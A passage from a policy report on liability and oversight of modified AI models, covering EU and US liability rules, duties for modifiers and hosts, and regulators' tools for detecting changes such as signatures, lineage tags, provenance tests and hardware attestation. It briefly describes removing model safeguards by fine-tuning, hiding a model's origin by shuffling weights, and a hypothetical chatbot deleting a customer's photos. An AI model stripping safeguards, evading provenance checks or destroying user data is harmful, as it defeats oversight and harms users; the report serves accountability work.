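This definition would probably cover few changes to open-weight models. A developer that publishes its weights under an open licence has authorised people to modify them, and it can anticipate fine-tuning, including attempts to remove safeguards. On the most natural reading, such changes are not substantial, so the original developer would remain strictly liable if its model was already unreasonably dangerous at release. A developer could try to avoid this by prohibiting some changes in its licence, but it can still reasonably anticipate changes that it prohibits. Someone who removed the safeguards to cause harm could be liable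 for intentional misuse instead.

The bill differs from the EU directive in two ways that matter to the bank. It covers financial losses, so a customer who lost money on reckless advice could sue. It also makes the deployer liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's reach. An American bank that used a foreign developer's model might have to pay for a defect in the original model and then try to recover the money from the developer.

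The exception for changes that reduce risk might cover the bank's cautious versions. But if the bank's steering vector also made answers in Spanish less relevant, an opponent could argue that the vector did not solely reduce risk. Even if the exception applied, it would give the bank only limited protection, because the bank designed the chatbot and so probably counts as a developer.

The bill has not advanced beyond the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Its ideas may return in other bills. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced legislation on hacking by AI agents. Hawley planned to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment,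 but this doesn't settle who is responsible for a change made between design and deployment.

Representative Lori Trahan has proposed making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). EconoTimes (*Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026) reports that Democrats are preparing further legislation after winning both chambers in the November elections. The Trump administration also favours using liability to enforce AI safety. Eastland (*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026) expects this to lead to disputes about who pays.

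### Regulating modifiers or original developers

Liability applies only after harm occurs, and claimants may struggle to prove who was careless. Williams and colleagues therefore consider rules that would apply earlier. They define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another developer's model by fine-tuning it or changing the software around it.

One option is to regulate these modifiers directly. A government could require them to register, update the model's documentation, test the modified version, restore damaged safeguards and report incidents. The regulator could then act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the original developer.

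The main difficulty is the number of people involved. Williams and colleagues note that Hugging Face hosts more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Small companies might leave the market or ignore the rules, and the regulator would have trouble checking them all.

Another option is to require the original developer to reduce the risks of later modification. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, but many of the possible duties depend on the developer controlling access to the model, and Williams and colleagues note that many would be impractical for open models. The table shows how this affects each duty.

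| Duty of the original developer | If customers use an API | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Test how modifications could increase risk | Possible before and after release | Most useful before release, because the developer can't withdraw copies |
| Leave a safety margin for likely modifications | Possible | Possible, but the developer must set it before release |
| Monitor modifications | Possible through the fine-tuning service | Fails for copies on other people's machines |
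| Vet customers | Possible before giving access | Fails once others can pass on the file |
| Limit the type or amount of fine-tuning | Possible through technical controls | Fails as a technical control; only a licence term remains |
| Prohibit dangerous changes in a licence | Developer can withdraw access after a breach | Developer may never discover the breach |
| Share information about the model | Possible | Possible |

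These duties are imperfect even for closed models. Customers can hide harmful training data from a developer's checks, and a developer might set up a subsidiary to make modifications that the developer is not allowed to make itself. Strict duties could also encourage developers to ban useful changes or store customers' conversations for longer.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both original developers and modifiers. Governments that regulate original developers should also require them to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments and to introduce safeguards where feasible. Governments should meanwhile monitor whether modified models cause harm, and regulate some modifiers directly if these measures are not enough. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, perhaps because it is hard to prove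 that a modification caused the harm.

They also sketch a possible rule that would apply only to modifiers of already regulated models. A modifier that had knowingly weakened a model's safeguards significantly, or had another reason to believe that the risk might have become unacceptable, would have to register and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken effective precautions.

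This rule would cover someone who deliberately removed the safeguards of a regulated model, however little computing power they used, but not the bank's cautious chatbot. Its weakness is that it depends on what the modifier knows. Fine-tuning on harmless data can damage safeguards by accident, so a company that tested its model might discover that the rule applied, while one that didn't test might never find out. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring a short safety test whenever someone fine-tunes a regulated model.

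### The bank and its hosting company

Suppose the bank's app lets the chatbot organise documents on a customer's phone, and after one of the four changes (a prompt, a steering vector, a bias or an adapter) the chatbot deletes the customer's family photographs. The EU directive covers this loss. The bank developed the chatbot and offers it under its own name, so the bank is its manufacturer whether or not the change was a substantial modification. Which of the four changes was made therefore doesn't affect whether the customer can sue the bank.

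To recover money from the model's developer, the bank would need to show that the original model also deletes photographs in the same situation. It can test this by undoing its change or running a copy of the original file. Even then, the bank may recover nothing if the developer supplied the model outside a commercial activity.

The bank might instead pay a host, a company that runs open-weight models on its own servers and sells access to them. Some hosts could let customers upload training data for an adapter or choose a steering vector. If the host's software applied the bank's vector at ten times the strength the bank chose, the host would have supplied a defective component and could be liable together with the bank. If the host correctly applied a harmful vector that the bank specified, it could argue that the defect came from the bank's instructions.

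The host is better placed than the original developer to prevent further harm. It can inspect training data, test an adapter before customers use it and switch off a steering vector after a complaint, whereas the original developer can do little about a copy on the host's servers. This difference could also matter under national tort law. Hacker and Holweg cite a 2013 judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to take reasonable steps to prevent defamatory autocomplete suggestions once it knew about them. A court could apply the same reasoning to a host that ignored reports about a harmful adapter.

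A government could also require hosts to vet customers and monitor modifications, which would restore some of the controls lost when a developer publishes a model's weights. These duties would affect businesses that pay for the convenience of a hosted model, but they would do little to stop someone who is determined to remove a model's safeguards and can run it on their own computer.

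## How a regulator could find out that a model was changed

Each of these legal tests depends on facts about what a company did to a model, and often only the company knows them. To apply the test based on which part was changed, a regulator has to compare the altered model with the original. The test based on computing power requires training records, and the one based on descent requires knowing which model came from which. The bank could provide all this information from its own files. If it has kept no records or doesn't want to share them, the regulator needs other evidence.

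### File hashes and signatures

A hash is a short number that a standard formula computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common formula, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters, for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single parameter out of 8 billion changes about half of the hash's bits. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. An inspector can therefore check a 16-gigabyte model for changes by comparing its hash with the original's.

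A digital signature adds evidence of who published the file. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models. The signing program lists every file in the model's folder, including the weights, configuration files and tokenizer, along with each file's hash, and one signature covers the whole list. According to *model-signing 1.1.1*, the documentation for Sigstore's open-source signing tool, the software confirms that the signature is valid, then recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed ones.

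A matching signature proves that the files are the ones the key's owner signed. It doesn't prove that the model is safe or that the owner trained it, since anyone can sign a copy of someone else's model. A mismatch proves that something changed but not what, because adding a bias, retraining every weight and correcting a typing error in a configuration file all produce the same result.

An inspector who has both files can learn more by subtracting one from the other. If the bank saved its steering vector as a bias, the inspector would find 4,096 new numbers at layer 16 and no other change in the parameters. If the bank merged its adapter, 64 tables of weights would differ from the originals. Apart from rounding, the difference in each table would have a rank of at most 16. This is a strong sign of LoRA, because full fine-tuning rarely produces differences of such low rank.

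Steering at run time and adapters stored in separate files don't change the model's own files. A system prompt usually doesn't either, but many models come with a template file that formats the conversation for the model. If the bank wrote its prompt into that template, the template's hash would change. A hash check can therefore give different results for the same prompt, depending on where the bank stored it.

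Signatures are also useful only if somebody checks them. The chipmaker NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), operators have to arrange the check themselves when a server downloads a model.

### Compressed copies

Many people run a compressed copy, which has a different hash from the signed original. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a file format popular for compressed models. None of the 198 repositories that contained a suitable file recorded enough information for an outsider to recreate the published file exactly.

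The missing information was mainly about the computer that did the compression, such as its processor type and compiler settings. Compression software sets a scale for each small block of weights, and tiny rounding differences between computers can change that scale. Two honest people can therefore compress the same model and get different files.

Better records would solve much of this problem. Liu and Tsai chose four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, but at first could not recreate any of the target compressed files. After they supplied a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact compression level for each table of weights, they recreated seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another. They also found a compiler setting that produced identical files on all the computers they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

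Without such records, a regulator can't treat a mismatch as proof of tampering. Liu and Tsai estimate that someone could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights, spread evenly through the model, without exceeding the ordinary variation between computers. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that is about 16 million weights. Their statistical check did not detect a carefully targeted edit. The person who compressed the model could sign the new file, but the signature would identify that person without showing that the file came from the original weights.

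### Declared lineage

On Hugging Face, developers can describe a model in a document called a model card and add a tag that names its base model. The tag can show whether the new model is a fine-tuned version, an adapter, a compressed copy or a merger of models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these tags to draw family trees from a collection of 1.86 million models.

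One family tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Granite 3.1 has 18 direct descendants, but only two of them have descendants of their own. Some other families are nearly 40 generations deep. The ten largest families grew slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelled off. A regulator that found a fault in a base model might therefore have to trace it through dozens of developers, and would have far fewer models to deal with if it acted early.

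The records get worse further down the family tree. A parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and the wording of about 30% of derived models' cards suggests that software wrote them. In 15% of the 320,065 parent-child pairs that Laufer and colleagues compared, the child has a different licence from its parent. For example, models descended from Gemma often list Apache 2.0, even though the older Gemma terms require developers to pass on their restrictions.

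Laufer and colleagues could follow only the links that developers had declared. Three studies from 2026 show how much is missing: *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues) and *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman).

| Study | Models examined | What developers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | 1.86 million | 67% have a model card |
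| *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* | 1.92 million | 29.6% name a base model; 7.1% name training data |
| Lan and colleagues | 2.75 million | 25.8% name a base model |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with more than 100 downloads | 73% give a licence; 39% name datasets; 25% give training settings |

A model trained from scratch has no base model to name, so a missing base-model tag is not always an omission. But Lan and colleagues estimate that 99.6% of models on Hugging Face were fine-tuned models by 2025. If that is even roughly right, most models without the tag do have a base model. Popular models are better documented, though 54.3% of the top fifth by downloads still lack the tag. Existing tags can also be wrong, because people copy them from other models' pages.

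Erfan and colleagues used a program to generate an AI bill of materials for each model from its public page. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's components, such as its base model, datasets and licence. The lists scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness. Every list had the required basic fields, such as a version number, but the part drawn from model cards was only 20% complete. Such a program can collect only what the developer wrote, and the score doesn't measure whether that information is true.

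Software can guess some of the missing entries in a model's metadata. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained to predict them from a model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. Derived models tend to lose general settings, such as temperature, and gain settings for a particular task. After the program filled the gaps, the number of chains showing how each model was made rose from 31,795 to 131,788. These predictions could help a regulator decide where to look, but they are too uncertain to prove what a developer did.

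Hugging Face's tags have no category for a steering vector. A developer could describe one in the model card, but nothing prompts them to. The bank keeps its model on its own servers and has not published a page for it, so none of its four versions would appear in these records.

### Comparing outputs to establish descent

When the records are missing or false, a regulator can compare the models themselves. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that needs only the ability to send prompts to each model. To check whether a suspected child came from a suspected parent, the tester does the following:

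1. Choose a large number of short, random prompts without an obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost every model continues it with "be".
2. Send the prompts to both models and to several control models, which do similar work but are known not to be ancestors of the child. Record the first token of each answer.
3. Calculate how often the child chooses the same token as the parent, and how often it chooses the same token as each control.
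4. Check whether the child agrees with the parent more than with every control, by more than chance would explain.

Suppose the child agrees with the parent on 40% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 30%. The test divides the difference by the amount of random variation one would expect if the two rates were really equal:

z = (0.40 − 0.30) / √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65 / 3,000) ≈ 8.1

A value this high would almost never occur by chance. If the child agreed with the parent on only 31% of the prompts, z would be about 0.8 and the tester could not conclude anything. The test becomes stricter as the number of controls increases, because making more comparisons raises the probability of a misleading result by chance.

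Nikolić and colleagues tried this test on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, it found 80% to 90% of the true parent-child pairs, and 90% to 95% of the pairs it reported were correct. With more prompts, it found more true pairs but also reported more false ones, because it began to pick up similarities between unrelated models. The researchers got similar results with only 500 prompts by choosing ones on which the known models disagreed.

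The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. Two medical models may agree simply because both specialize in medicine, so a tester who compares them only with general chatbots could wrongly conclude that one came from the other. With only four controls picked at random, fewer than 10% of the reported pairs were correct in the more varied of two collections. Most of the models in that collection were derived from others, so a regulator who screened mainly independent models would probably find that a larger share of its positive results were false.

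The test shows where a model came from, not whether anyone changed it. An unaltered copy of the bank's model would match its parent, and all four cautious versions probably would too. An outsider also can't distinguish the run-time steering vector from the saved bias, because both produce the same answers. Nikolić and colleagues did not test models whose origin the developers had disguised.

### Comparing weights

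A regulator who can download both models can get stronger evidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the internal units of a layer have no natural order. An engineer can swap two units, together with their connections, without changing any of the model's answers. The order depends on the random numbers at the start of training. A fine-tuned copy keeps this order, so its fifth unit is likely to resemble the fifth unit of the original. There is no reason to expect that resemblance between two models trained from separate random starts.

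The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the paired units appear in the same order in both models. If a layer had only four units, two unrelated models would match by chance once in 24 times. Real layers have thousands of units, and the test combines results from many layers, so a chance match is extremely unlikely.

Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter version. The test identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had received 750 billion tokens of further training, or 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2. By that measure, a company could exceed the European Commission's one-third threshold and a regulator could still identify the original model from the weights.

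Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, which doesn't affect the model's performance. Zhu and colleagues therefore made a version that compares two tables of weights whose units have to be shuffled together. It still recognised related models after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It has no mathematically guaranteed error rate, but it behaved as expected on 141 unrelated pairs.

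Other methods of comparing weights vary in how well they work after a model is changed. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that extensive fine-tuning clearly lowered the scores of two older methods, while the score of a newer one stayed close to the maximum of 1. In *Who Built This Model?* (2026), a score for shared ancestry stayed at 0.999 or above after compression, the removal of up to 30% of the weights, and merging. The merging test was an easy case because the merged models were two variants of the same base model.

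Distillation is harder to detect. That paper also reports a score of at least 0.999 for a distilled model, but the score compares the model with the one that supplied its starting weights, not with the teacher it learned to imitate. Zhu and colleagues count a student trained from its own random starting weights as independent, even if it learned everything from the teacher's answers. A developer whose licence treats such a student as a derivative would need other evidence, such as records of the prompts sent to the teacher.

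Developers can also plant a fingerprint in advance by training a model to give a secret response to certain inputs. According to *KinGuard* (2026), brief fine-tuning with LoRA erased one such fingerprint, and merging the model with another quickly erased two. The paper's own method survived both. A fingerprint helps a developer recognise its model later, but it doesn't reveal what somebody else changed.

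### Registers of models and modifications

A regulator can't compare a model with its original if nobody has kept the original. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository where developers would deposit unmodified versions of their general-purpose models. These would be used for the comparison they suggest in liability cases. The EU database under Article 71 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems and holds descriptions, not models.

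Hacker and Holweg would encourage deposits through liability law. If a developer hadn't deposited its model, courts could presume that the original model was at fault unless the developer proved otherwise. This presumption would require a new law. The developer could still keep its model secret by showing evidence to a neutral third party under a confidentiality agreement. But a small developer that couldn't afford a lawsuit might not regard the repository as voluntary.

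They also propose a second voluntary register, in which companies that modify models would record the main features of their versions. Unlike a hash check, this register could cover every technique, including steering at run time. The bank could enter its vector's layer, strength and purpose in a few lines. But companies would choose what to report, and the people a regulator most wants to find are the least likely to report anything.

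A compulsory register would have to handle a very large number of models. Erfan and colleagues count 1,145,805 new model repositories on Hugging Face in 2025, up from 100,576 in 2022. Spending ten minutes on each of the 2025 repositories would take more than 100 full-time officials a year. A register could accept entries automatically and examine only some of them, or cover only models above a certain level of capability.

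### Hardware that vouches for a running model

Some processors can provide better evidence of which model customers are using than files and registers, which don't prove it. They do this through attestation. The processor loads the software into a protected area, computes a hash of it, and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If the hash also covers the model's weights, an outsider can confirm that a particular program ran a particular model without seeing either.

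Erfan and colleagues list several research systems that apply this idea to AI. Atlas records the stages of a model's development, Laminator produces verifiable statements about a model's properties, and AICert links training settings and hashes of the data to proof from the hardware. Such records could also replace some rough estimates of training compute.

Whether attestation would reveal a steering vector depends on what the hash covers. If it covers the steering code and the vector's 4,096 numbers, any change to them produces a different hash. The hash may stay the same if the software loads the vector later from another file, or if a server loads adapters while running. A hash also doesn't show what was changed, so a regulator who saw an unfamiliar one would still have to ask the bank for its code.

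The bank could also show the regulator an attested server and use a different one for its customers. Customers' apps could prevent this by checking the server's attestation each time they connect.

An inspector with full access to the server could find the steering vector by running the same text through the original model and the bank's version and subtracting one set of activations from the other. The activations would match through layer 15, apart from rounding. Immediately after layer 16, they would differ by the same 4,096 numbers for every token, whether the bank added the vector at run time or saved it as a bias. An adapter would produce differences that vary from token to token. If the bank steered the model only when customers asked about investments, the inspector would have to include such questions in the text to detect the change.

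The European Commission can demand such access only from model providers. It may therefore need to show that the bank's change made the bank a provider before it can obtain the best evidence of that change.

| Evidence | System prompt | Steering vector at run time | Vector saved as a bias | Separate adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the original model's files | Unchanged, unless the prompt is in the template | Unchanged | Changed | Unchanged |
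| Hugging Face's base-model tag | No category | No category | No exact category | Has its own category |
| Test of descent | Finds the parent, not the change | Finds the parent, not the change | Finds the parent, not the change | Finds the parent, not the change |
| Register of modifications | If the company reports it | If the company reports it | If the company reports it | If the company reports it |
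| Attestation | If the hash covers the prompt | If the hash covers the vector | If the hash covers the weights | If the hash covers the adapter |

### Costs and privacy

Signing a model is cheap because the software is free and a developer can sign a 17-megabyte adapter with one command. Attestation costs more because it requires suitable processors and compatible software, so a small developer would probably have to rent both from a cloud company. The regulator pays for tests of whether one model was derived from another, but a developer wrongly accused of copying a model might have to hire experts or open its training records to clear its name.

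Signatures can also affect developers' privacy. Sigstore's public service records each signing in a log that anyone can search and nobody can edit. This makes false claims easier to detect, but a hobbyist who signs with an email address may leave that address in the log permanently. The OMS format allows developers to use their own keys or a private log instead. A regulator could accept such signatures from individuals, although an unfamiliar key is weaker evidence of who signed.

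A register that collected models or adapters would create a greater privacy risk than one that collected hashes. Models can memorise parts of their training data, so an adapter trained on customers' conversations might reveal personal information to anyone who obtained the file. The bank could avoid this by giving the register only the adapter's hash and a short description, and keeping the file itself in case an investigator needs it.
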